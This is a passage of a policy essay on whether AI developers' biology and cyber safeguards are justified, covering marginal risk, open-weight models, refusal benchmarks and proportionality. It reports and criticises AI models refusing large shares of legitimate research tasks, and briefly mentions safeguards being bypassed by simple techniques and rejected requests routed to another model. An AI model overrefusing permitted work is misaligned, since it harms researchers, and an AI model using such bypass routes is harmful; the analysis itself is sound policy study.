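Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends the broad block on the grounds that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. That is a fair defence of a temporary measure, since users were probably better off having Fable 5 without biology than not having it at all. The defence would have become weaker every month if Anthropic had stopped working on the classifier.

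One argument against demanding more evidence for broad restrictions is that attackers disguise dangerous requests as ordinary research. They may easily evade a narrow filter, so a restriction may have to be broad to work. This is a good reason to test how much protection the extra breadth provides. If blocking ten times as many questions stops only a few more attackers, the extra blocking needs its own justification.

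The duration of a restriction also matters, because the third premise of the precautionary argument, that better evidence won't arrive in time, is most plausible in the days before a launch. A year later, the developer has had time to run trials, and if it hasn't run them, its uncertainty is partly its own fault. Similarly, most legal systems let the police stop someone briefly on a suspicion that would never justify a prison sentence. The danger may also grow as people learn to use a model better, so an old restriction may still be justified. But a developer that keeps one in place should be able to justify it with more than its original doubt.

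It is much less clear what would lead a developer to lift a restriction. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards because it had built a better classifier, not because it had found the model less dangerous. Low test scores are unlikely to lead a developer to lift a restriction, because newer models rarely get them. Developers also have little reason to keep investigating once a restriction is in place. Anthropic writes in the Mythos 5.1 card that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed the threshold when the necessary safeguards are already in place. This saves effort, but it can leave a precaution in force indefinitely because nobody is checking whether it is needed.

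A larger laboratory trial could help, even though it couldn't measure a tiny chance directly. Suppose experts agreed that an attacker without the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a trial showed that the model multiplies novices' success by at most 1.5. If the same ratio held for a whole attack, the model would add at most 0.5 in 10,000, half the break-even figure in the example. The trial with 153 novices put the limit at about 2.6 for a typical task, which would allow an added chance of up to 1.6 in 10,000, above break-even. A trial perhaps several times larger, with current models, could therefore strengthen the case for or against restricting access. The conclusion would still depend on the agreed starting chance and on the assumption that harmless tasks are a fair guide to an attack.

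In cybersecurity, a developer could repeat the tests that justified the restriction. Once software makers have fixed the flaws that Astra found, OpenAI could run the model against the same browser and operating system again. If the model kept failing there and on other well-protected systems, OpenAI would have a good reason to relax the limits. Biology has no test that a model could fail so clearly, so a developer has to decide in advance what evidence would justify relaxing its limits. With each precautionary determination, the developer could publish the result that would end the determination and the date by which it will review the decision. Anthropic could do this in its regular Risk Reports.

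## Do restrictions prevent harm when other models are available?

A developer that defends a restriction on the grounds of third-party harm has to show both that the model could cause the harm and that the restriction prevents some of it. A filter protects nobody if everyone it stops can get the same help from another model. The invented example with 20 attempted attacks a year left out this possibility, because attackers stopped by the filter had no other source of help.

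### Baselines from before today's models

The companies' thresholds also leave out the help available from other current models. OpenAI defines its High threshold for biology and chemistry by the help a model gives compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a team that would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist, and a footnote suggests imagining that this team has only the best AI models of 2023. Google measures all its misuse thresholds against a baseline without generative AI (AI that writes text or makes images). Google gives no year, so its baseline can include newer search engines and laboratory equipment, but never chatbots.

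Suppose a novice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack with the tools of 2021, and a company's new model would raise it to 6 in 10,000. The best model available without safeguards already raises it to 5.5 in 10,000. The new model therefore adds 5 in 10,000 compared with 2021, as in the original example, but only 0.5 in 10,000 compared with what attackers can get today. With the other inputs unchanged, a filter on the new model would prevent 5 deaths a year instead of 50. Preventing those 5 deaths is worth $50 million, half of what the filter costs users.

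If the other model becomes as capable as the new one, the filter prevents no harm. The new model still stays over the threshold, because the threshold is defined relative to the tools people had in 2021.

A fixed baseline is still useful because small increases in risk can add up across models. Suppose a threshold is set at an added risk of 1 in 10,000, and each of ten successive models adds 0.5 in 10,000 to the risk from the one before. If every developer compared its model only with the previous one, no model would cross the threshold, yet together they would have added 5 in 10,000. A fixed baseline is the right way to measure how dangerous AI has become, but to find out what its own filter achieves, a developer has to compare its model with the ones attackers can use now.

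### What each company may do when a rival is careless

All three companies allow for this second comparison, which they call marginal risk. OpenAI's framework covers the case where another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements on three conditions:

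1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

The third condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but it is weakest when the rival has hardly any safeguards. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic staff, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. OpenAI could let its own safeguards fail half the time and still be more protective than Z.ai.

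Even if the three conditions aren't met, other companies' models can affect OpenAI's decisions. The Safety Advisory Group considers the risk those models already pose, among other factors, when it decides whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much weight the group gave this risk.

Google has more freedom than OpenAI because its clause contains neither of OpenAI's last two conditions. When Google assesses the remaining risk, it can consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that if those models are about as capable as its own and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. Google also acknowledges that some of its measures would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", though its users bear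 the restrictions either way.

Williams and Freund trace a narrower exception to Anthropic's 2023 policy, which allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Since February 2026, Anthropic has used its collective action argument to justify promising less from the start. If it goes ahead partly because other developers already pose a high risk, it has to publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

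Under its policy, Anthropic also commits to matching its competitors' protections, and to delaying its own models until it can, if every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A model counts as comparably advanced only if it meets the threshold for automated research, so this commitment does not yet help users or victims of today's models.

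### Is marginal risk the right measure?

The argument for marginal risk follows from the harm principle. Mill allowed compulsion in order to prevent harm, and a measure that prevents none has only drawbacks. A vaccine designer who gets half an answer loses just as much even if the model that withheld the rest is far ahead of the tools of 2021. A useless filter may even do damage by sending an attacker to a model running on a private computer, where the developer can't notice the conversation and report it.

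The main objection to this argument is that every developer can make it. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and an attacker needs only one unfiltered model. The first two companies to add filters prevent no harm, because the attacker can still use the third model. The third company's filter prevents all the harm, but only because the other two models already have filters. If each company decides that its own filter would be pointless because the others have none, all three models stay unfiltered, even though three filters together would have stopped the attacker.

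Derek Parfit discussed this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter changed the outcome, but both acted wrongly. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that act alone harms no one.

This answers a developer that excuses itself by pointing to what its rivals are doing at the same time. It is a weaker answer once somebody has published the weights of an equally capable model, because developers can then no longer prevent the harm by acting together. So marginal risk seems a fair measure when the alternative is already available and nobody can withdraw it. It is a poor measure when the alternative is only expected, or when its developer could still add a filter. OpenAI's wording excludes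 models that are only expected, because it requires confirmation that a rival has built one, but the rival need not have released it and could still add a filter. Anthropic's second version was looser, because it was enough for a rival to be on its way to a threshold.

Developers also have a commercial interest in the answer. Williams and Freund warn that a clause of this kind creates an incentive to argue that the added risk is small even when it isn't, and they worry that other companies will use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A developer that restricts a model because it "cannot rule out" a danger should apply the same standard to the claim that a rival's model is just as dangerous. It can't be confident that the rival's model gives the same uplift in biology if it can't measure the uplift from its own.

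### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, because users can keep copies and pass them on without the original safeguards. The benefit of restricting a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, therefore depends heavily on how soon an open-weight model catches up.

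*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the leading open-weight models on December 3 and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a general index of ability. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own index. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2, the version before GLM-5.3. For cybersecurity, there are also AISI's tests from July 2026 and Barry's comparison, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October. The only biological comparison is by the nonprofit SaferAI, reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

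| Field | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leader | 93 days | Raschka |
| Overall | Amazon Ergo, the American leader | 177 days | Raschka |
| Overall | Average of the best models since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | CAISI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
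| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Biology | GLM-5.2 | "A few months" | The Next Web |

The lag depends on when it is measured as well as on the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4. The lag has grown by a day each day since, and will drop when a better open-weight model is released. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but the date of public release is what matters for restrictions on the public.

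Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general, but CAISI's suggest the opposite. The lag doesn't show a steady trend either. AISI found that the cyber lag had shrunk from 6–10 months in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an overall lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

AISI's tests also suggest that switching to an open-weight model is easy. AISI had models attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. A long run cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Safeguards did little to stop the models, since the only refusals AISI mentions came from DeepSeek's model, and a few retries overcame them. But the simulated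 network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show what either model could do against a well-protected company.

The biological evidence is much more limited. SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks it was given that could serve both research and weapons. "A few months" could mean two or seven. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so they can't make up for the limited evidence on biology. Even equal scores on biology tests would leave some doubt, because novices with models gained far less in the laboratory trial than on written questions. Two models with the same score might differ in how well they help someone whose experiment has failed.

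### What a few months buys

In the original example, the filter prevents 50 deaths a year, worth $500 million, and costs users $100 million a year. Suppose an equally capable model without safeguards appears three months after the launch. In those three months the filter prevents 12.5 deaths, worth $125 million, at a cost of $25 million. After that it prevents almost no deaths but still costs $100 million a year. If the developer keeps the filter, its total cost will equal its total benefit 15 months after the launch. If the other model appears after seven months instead, the filter prevents about 29 deaths, and its total cost equals its total benefit after 35 months.

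So a restriction is still useful when the lag is short, but for less time. The calculation assumes that models gain the dangerous ability in a single step. If each new closed model is more dangerous than the last, every release starts a new period in which a filter prevents harm. In that case the filter needs to cover only what open-weight models can't yet do, and the developer can make the rest available.

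A delay does more good if defenders use it. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, only to a group of trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had access to similar models. GLM-5.3 ended that head start after about five months. The vulnerability count comes from Anthropic, which chose to restrict the model, and it measures flaws found rather than flaws fixed or attacks prevented. Defenders might also have found some of the flaws with weaker models. Still, the count is the best evidence that a temporary restriction can do lasting good. Once everyone has repaired a flaw, attackers who later get a better model can't exploit it.

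Uren (2026) took the opposite view in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He read a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an acceptance that nobody could keep these abilities from malicious users any longer. That seems right in the long run but premature. The best open-weight model in June was GLM-5.2, and both AISI and CAISI judged its cyber ability to be about equal to that of a closed model from February, before the large jump that came with Mythos Preview in April. Defenders still had some weeks or months to use a better model than attackers had.

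A head start is also less useful if fixes reach users slowly. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

A delay of the same length probably allows less preparation in biology. Software makers can send a repair to millions of computers in days, but building a vaccine factory or a stockpile of masks takes far longer than the lag. In justifying its security levels, Google similarly cites the difficulty of defending against some biological and chemical threats and the potential for automated defence against cyberattacks. A biology filter still prevents whatever attacks would have happened during the lag, but a developer can't assume that the world will be safer afterwards. The developer's case would be stronger if it could say how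 governments or laboratories were using the time to prepare.

### Refusing to take part

When a restriction prevents little harm, a developer may still feel that it should not be the one to help. *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Jonathan Glover, 1975) examines the usual replies, including the claim that a single contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. Later, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the difference that any one bandit makes, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover divides up the harm, so that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of what happens to each of the 100 villagers. A developer therefore can't dismiss an added risk just because it is too small for any experiment to detect.

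Another reply is that somebody else will do it anyway. This is harder to dismiss, because if it is true, refusing leaves the victims no better off. Someone who judges acts by their results would then have to justify refusing by its side effects, such as its influence on other people.

Bernard Williams thought that judging a choice only by its results ignores the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves. *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) describes George, an unemployed chemist in poor health with small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. Judged by results, George should apparently accept. Williams objected that telling George to ignore his deepest convictions whenever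 doing so would produce better results is an attack on his integrity.

Anthropic's collective action argument, that less careful developers will set the pace if the careful one stops, is close to the older colleague's. Its promise to keep its protections against known weapons whatever its rivals do is more like George's refusal. The two are compatible, since a person could take a job at a company and still decline to do certain things there. But the more easily attackers can use other models, the more the case for that promise depends on a reason like George's rather than on the number of lives it saves.

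Integrity is a limited reason for restrictions, and it doesn't require a company to block whole subjects. George and his family suffer most of the consequences of his refusal, whereas a filter burdens users who never shared the developer's scruple. George also knows what the laboratory is for, while a developer knows that nearly everyone who asks about viruses is harmless. Answering a vaccine designer doesn't make a company an accomplice to a stranger who later misuses the same facts. If a user reveals a plan to poison a reservoir, the company should refuse to help even if other models would agree, and that refusal hurts no honest user.

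### Setting an example and staying out of court

Anthropic hopes to spread its industry-wide recommendations partly by example, and there are some signs that this is working. Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled their frameworks on its policy. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced a two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3's weights, to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. This resembles what Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, though Z.ai may have had its own reasons. The released model's safeguards were still easy to bypass, so if Z.ai was following Anthropic's example, it did so only in part.

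A restriction meant to set an example can still prevent harm to third parties, but only if other developers follow it. Users are restricted now, though other developers may never follow. A developer that justifies restrictions this way should be able to name the practices that others have copied, and should drop any that nobody has copied after a year or two.

Legal liability is a more ordinary reason for restrictions. A company whose model helped an attacker could face lawsuits and investigations, and could not safely rely on the defence that another model would have helped just as much. This is a good reason for a business to be careful, but it protects the company, and a company that acts on it should not describe the result as preventing mass deaths.

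Where a law requires the safeguard, the company must comply whatever its rivals do, and the legislature, rather than the company, must show that the rule prevents harm. Unlike a single company, a legislature could require all three filters at once, so that none of the three companies could excuse itself by pointing to the other two. Anthropic thinks the best way to implement its recommendations is for outside bodies to judge every frontier developer's safety arguments, with countries harmonising their standards. That would work better for models still in development than for published ones, since no government can recall weights that people have copied to their own computers.

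## Can the danger from a few justify limits on everyone?

Even a filter that stops attackers mostly restricts people who would never attack anyone. Schoolteachers and vaccine designers are refused answers because of what a stranger might do with them. The danger to the stranger's victims explains why a developer should stop the stranger, but it doesn't explain why a teacher should be refused answers too.

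This gap is easy to miss because people use "the harm principle" for two different ideas, as *'Remote Harms' and the Two Harm Principles* (Duff and Marshall, 2014) points out. The Harmful Conduct Principle gives a reason to criminalise conduct that wrongfully causes or risks harm to others. The Harm Prevention Principle gives a reason to criminalise conduct if doing so would efficiently prevent harm to others. The vaccine designer's question wrongs nobody, so only the second principle could support blocking it. Duff and Marshall (2015) don't ask anyone to choose between the two, but a developer that relies on prevention alone can't treat the designer as a wrongdoer and has to explain why the burden is fair.

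### When somebody else makes the harmful choice

In *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996), the legal theorist Andreas von Hirsch calls a harm remote when the conduct leads to damage only through some further event. For example, a drunk driver may get home safely, and one factory's waste may be harmless until it mixes with the waste of others. In the cases closest to AI misuse, the further event is another person's decision to commit a crime.

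Von Hirsch thought that in such cases lawmakers must weigh the size and likelihood of the harm against the value of the conduct, and must also be able to fairly impute the harm to the person the law restricts. Adults normally answer for their own choices, so a person shares responsibility for someone else's crime only if they were involved in it, for instance by encouraging or knowingly assisting it. A shop that sells a customer a kitchen knife isn't responsible if he later stabs someone, unless he told the seller whom he planned to stab before the sale.

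Dennis Baker applies similar reasoning to begging in *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*. According to the "broken windows" theory, beggars make an area look unpoliced and so attract criminals. Baker objects to criminalising begging to deter these criminals, because the criminals make their own choices.

The vaccine designer has even less to do with an attack than the beggar, because the designer's question never reaches the attacker, who gets help from the developer. Fair imputation is therefore a reason for the developer to be careful about what it supplies, but not a reason to hold anything against the designer, whose question only resembles the attacker's.

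A better comparison is a bag search at an airport. Nobody accuses the passengers of carrying bombs. They put up with the search because it is quick, everyone goes through it, and nothing happens to them if their bags are clean. A filter that occasionally withholds an answer, whoever the user is, is roughly similar, but one that shuts virologists out of a tool they need for work is much less so, because a small group bears most of the burden.

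Douglas Husak's *Overcriminalization* (2008) sets stricter conditions for offences that can be punished before anyone is harmed, such as possessing explosives or burglary tools. The risk must be substantial, and the prohibition must actually reduce it. The state must also be entitled to punish someone who causes the same harm deliberately and directly, and the offender must be culpable to some degree for the harm risked. An honest question about how viruses escape immunity creates hardly any risk, and the person asking it is not culpable, so a law against asking it would fail Husak's test.

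A developer needs less evidence to refuse a request than to ban an account or report its owner to the police, because a refusal is not a punishment. A ban or a police report is more like a punishment, so the developer should have evidence about the account's owner and not just about the kind of question they asked.

### Guns, poisons and libraries

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in gun control, since most gun owners never shoot anyone. Nicholas Dixon's *Why We Should Ban Handguns in the United States* (1993) defends a ban mainly by comparing countries' rates of handgun ownership and murder. On this view, banning ownership only for known criminals wouldn't be enough, because some killers have no record and criminals can steal guns from honest owners.

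Michael Huemer disagrees in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?* (2003). He argues that people have a right to own guns, partly for recreation but mainly for self-defence. He compares a state that disarms someone who would otherwise have fought off a murderer to an accomplice who holds the victim down. He concludes that a ban would be justified only if it prevented many more deaths than it caused, and he doesn't think the evidence shows that it would.

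Hugh LaFollette takes a middle position in *Gun Control* (2000). He considers guns inherently dangerous, because people design them to injure, and doubts that owning one is a fundamental right. He suggests making owners strictly liable for harm done with their guns, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful.

A general-purpose model resembles a gun in that the harm depends on the user's choice and the supplier can't identify the dangerous users in advance. But the model isn't designed to injure people, and most of its uses have nothing to do with injury. Huemer's argument applies much better to cybersecurity than to biology. A hospital's security staff may need the same help as the criminals attacking the hospital, whereas a virology answer gives no one an immediate defense against an epidemic. A vaccine laboratory does defend people, but it takes months. LaFollette's liability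 scheme would encourage developers to be careful, but no company could cover the damages from a pandemic.

Poison, which Mill discussed, resembles an AI model in having both honest and criminal uses. The comparison fails because a buyer uses poison up and has to come back for more, while a user can copy a model's answer indefinitely. A poison seller also hands over the whole substance, whereas a developer that keeps the model on its own computers can decide whether to answer each request.

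Defenders of open access prefer to compare a model to a library, where adults may read about diseases without giving a reason. The comparison works for textbook facts, but a model, unlike a library book, can also look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, or write and test an attack on a computer network. The same model can resemble a library in one conversation and a hired expert in the next, so a developer shouldn't use any of the three comparisons to set a rule for the whole product.

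### Ten attackers among 100 million users

Suppose 100 million people use a model and ten of them are planning an attack. A classifier that catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag, on average, 9.5 attackers and about 100,000 harmless people. About one in 10,500 of the people flagged would be an attacker.

The classifier is still informative, because a flag raises a user's chance of being an attacker from 1 in 10 million to about 950 times that. This may be enough to justify withholding an answer, but a developer that reported everyone flagged would be accusing 100,000 innocent people.

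A second check can greatly reduce the number of harmless people flagged. Suppose it flags 95% of the remaining attackers and 1% of the remaining harmless people. That leaves nine attackers and 1,000 harmless people, so about one in 112 of those still flagged is an attacker. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, which may not be true if both react to the same words.

The effect of an error rate also depends on whether it applies to people or to requests. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, someone who makes 1,000 a year has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of at least one wrong block. Repeated requests also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each request has a 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. But an attack usually takes more than one answer, and anyone who keeps a record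 of the blocked attempts can treat them as a warning.

Real classifiers can have error rates in this range on ordinary traffic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that an early version, aimed mainly at chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic said the model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Both figures are averages over people who mostly never ask about biology or hacking, so they are weak evidence of how likely a virologist is to be blocked.

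The term "false positive" can also mislead here. Anthropic uses it for blocked requests that a classifier was not supposed to block. The classifier on Fable 5 is supposed to block virology questions even from harmless scientists, so blocking them does not count as a false positive. A developer could therefore truthfully report a false-positive rate of zero while refusing every virologist.

### What researchers lose

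Studies that use tasks typical of scientists' work find much higher refusal rates. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The task was the same within each set, but the target changed from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. They put each request to 19 models five times in May 2026. The table gives the results for six of the models.

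| Model | Refused, ordinary human protein | Refused, most sensitive target | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |

A large gap means refusals depend on the target, not just the subject. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, refusals of the ordinary requests more than doubled, while refusals of the most sensitive ones couldn't rise because they were already at 100%. On this test, users lost answers without any gain in protection. A higher refusal rate isn't necessarily better in the third column, since those requests also had a legitimate research purpose. The test also doesn't measure how well each model withstands someone trying to trick it.

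*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that hid a hazard, usually in an attached data file. One routine task, for example, resembled work on an antivenom, and one hazardous task was to help produce an unnamed protein that turned out to be a toxin. Across 16 combinations of model and software, agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

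Taken at face value, a refusal from such a system makes it slightly less likely that the request was dangerous, whereas a flag in the invented example made an attacker 950 times as likely. The comparison slightly understates the filters' accuracy, because the experts kept alarming words out of the hazardous tasks, while the routine ones were full of them. But a competent attacker would avoid those words too. Most refusals came from filters outside the model. With GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of routine tasks and the model declined 4%.

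Refusals do more damage when an agent is working on a long task, because a single refusal can end the job. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of being refused, the agent finishes only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of protein-design agents in which three of six leading models refused every task.

Complaints about this go back to at least 2025, when Noever and McKee found that one Claude model refused 73% of scientific questions about controlled substances, while a Mistral model tried to answer them all. In May 2026 the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who helped write BioSecBench-Refusal, described his daily experience with frontier AI as "one of frustration", according to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*.

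The loss is smaller when a weaker model answers in place of a refusal, as happens with Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI on graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The older model therefore recovered most of what the filter took away, but this also suggests that the filter was blocking many questions that a less restricted model would already answer. Over the full set of tests, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the loss was much larger on some tests than on others.

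Some of the sharpest complaints in cybersecurity concerned a June 2026 US government order that Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, complained in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) of a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* includes a warning that a blunt restriction could slow software repairs, split up teams and push people into less visible workarounds. Nationality is also a very poor predictor of who will attack, so a rule based on it burdens many people while doing little to identify attackers.

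Anthropic acknowledges that it expected the broad biology block to frustrate legitimate users, and defends it by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic. Even after the August update, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Its solution for researchers is vetted access.

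From September, Anthropic let all users search source code for vulnerabilities with Claude Fable 5.1. It kept a wider safety margin for other cyber uses because the model was more capable. Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more blocking than with Claude Opus 5.

### Suitability, necessity and balance

Courts in Germany and the European Union, among others, use a proportionality test for measures that restrict people's rights. A measure must be suitable (it helps achieve a legitimate aim) and necessary (no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well), and its benefit must justify the burden. The test doesn't bind private developers writing their own rules, but it separates three objections that critics of filters often treat as one.

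Filters work against attackers who don't hide what they want. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with an explicitly harmful purpose, and seven models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and all four Anthropic models, refused every one in all five attempts. Models did much worse on disguised hazards, so a filter's benefit depends on how many attackers fail to disguise their requests. It also depends on whether those attackers can use another model.

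It is harder to show that the limits are necessary. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi defends Fable 5's filters by arguing that the realistic alternative was to give everyone the older Opus all the time, rather than the unfiltered model. This is a good answer to users who want no filter, but it doesn't address those who want a more precise one, which Anthropic's own August update showed was possible.

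Grok 4.20's results support the same conclusion, since it refused all fifteen explicitly harmful requests and only 3% of the ordinary ones. Fifteen requests are too few to establish that it protects as well as Claude, but they are enough that a developer whose model refuses most ordinary protein design requests should have to show what the extra refusals achieve.

| Measure | Who bears the burden | When it works | Main weakness |
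|---|---|---|---|
| Broad filter | Anyone who asks about the subject | Before the answer | Blocks many harmless people |
| Narrow filter | People whose requests resemble the most dangerous tasks | Before the answer | Easier to get around with a disguised request |
| Monitoring after the fact | All users, through lost privacy | After the answer | Can't take an answer back |
| Screening DNA orders | Buyers of synthetic DNA | Before the material arrives | Protects only against some biological attacks |

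A narrow filter needs a definition of what it should let through. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* offers one by sorting test questions into those that models should refuse for everyone, those they should answer only for verified researchers, and those they should always answer. The last group has 144 questions, some deliberately close to the boundary. If a developer published its refusal rate on such a set, outsiders would have a direct measure of how often its filter blocks questions it should allow.

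Monitoring suits biology better than cybersecurity in that investigators may have more time to intervene. Someone who gets a dangerous answer about a virus still has weeks or months of laboratory work to do, while an automated cyberattack may be over in hours. Monitoring can also use signs that don't appear in any single question. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five suspected cases of dangerous biology research. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic suspected in each case that the researchers had government or military links in a country it had banned, had deliberately hidden their identities and locations, or both.

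One case shows why monitoring and blocking work better together. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes a request for help with a grant proposal to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and more dangerous. Anthropic blocked the request and later discovered that the researchers were using a platform that got around its regional restrictions and automatically sent rejected requests to another company's model. The block alone may therefore have achieved little, but the investigation gave Anthropic information it could share with others. The proposal might also have served vaccine research, so even a detailed investigation may not reveal what a user intended.

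Screening DNA orders burdens far fewer people than filtering questions to a model. Suppliers compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying, so a student who only wants to understand a virus isn't affected. Wintermute and colleagues describe screening as one of several layers of defence, none of which can replace the others. It can't stop an attacker who gets a pathogen some other way or finds a supplier that doesn't screen. Models may also help people evade the checks, as SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggested, so a developer that relies on screening still has a reason to filter requests for help with evasion, though this doesn't justify a broad filter on virology.

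*Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) points out that in biology a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm. That is true of a single case, but in the example with 100 million users there were about 10,500 false alarms for each attacker caught. Whether limits on everyone are justified therefore depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that the model would raise each attacker's chance of killing 10,000 people by 5 in 10,000, and that preventing a death is worth $10 million. Stopping one attacker is then worth 0.0005 × 10,000 × $10 million = $50 million, and stopping 9.5 of them is worth $475 million. If each of the 100,000 harmless people loses an answer worth $20, the total cost is $2 million and the filter is easily justified. If the classifier is just as accurate but the 100,000 people are biologists who each lose a tool worth $10,000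 a year, the cost is $1 billion, more than twice the benefit.

Neither the low share of attackers among flagged users nor the size of the possible catastrophe settles whether a filter is justified. A minor, occasional interruption can be proportionate even if almost everyone it affects is innocent. Excluding a whole profession requires either much better evidence of uplift than the biology trials have so far provided or a workable way for its members to regain access. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose matching the conditions of access to a system's capability and possible harm, and warn against using fear of frontier systems to justify locking down low-risk ones. Within a single model, the same reasoning supports looser conditions for a question about lab results than for a request to redesign a virus.

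### Too broad, or paternalist?

A rule can block far too many people without being paternalist. Users who are needlessly refused often complain that the company is treating them like children, and sometimes it is. One test is to imagine that the developer had a perfect detector of attackers. If a filter meant for poisoners blocked a nurse's question about a toxin, the detector would clear the nurse and the developer would have no reason left to refuse. If the developer still refused because the nurse might harm themselves with the toxin, the refusal would be paternalist.

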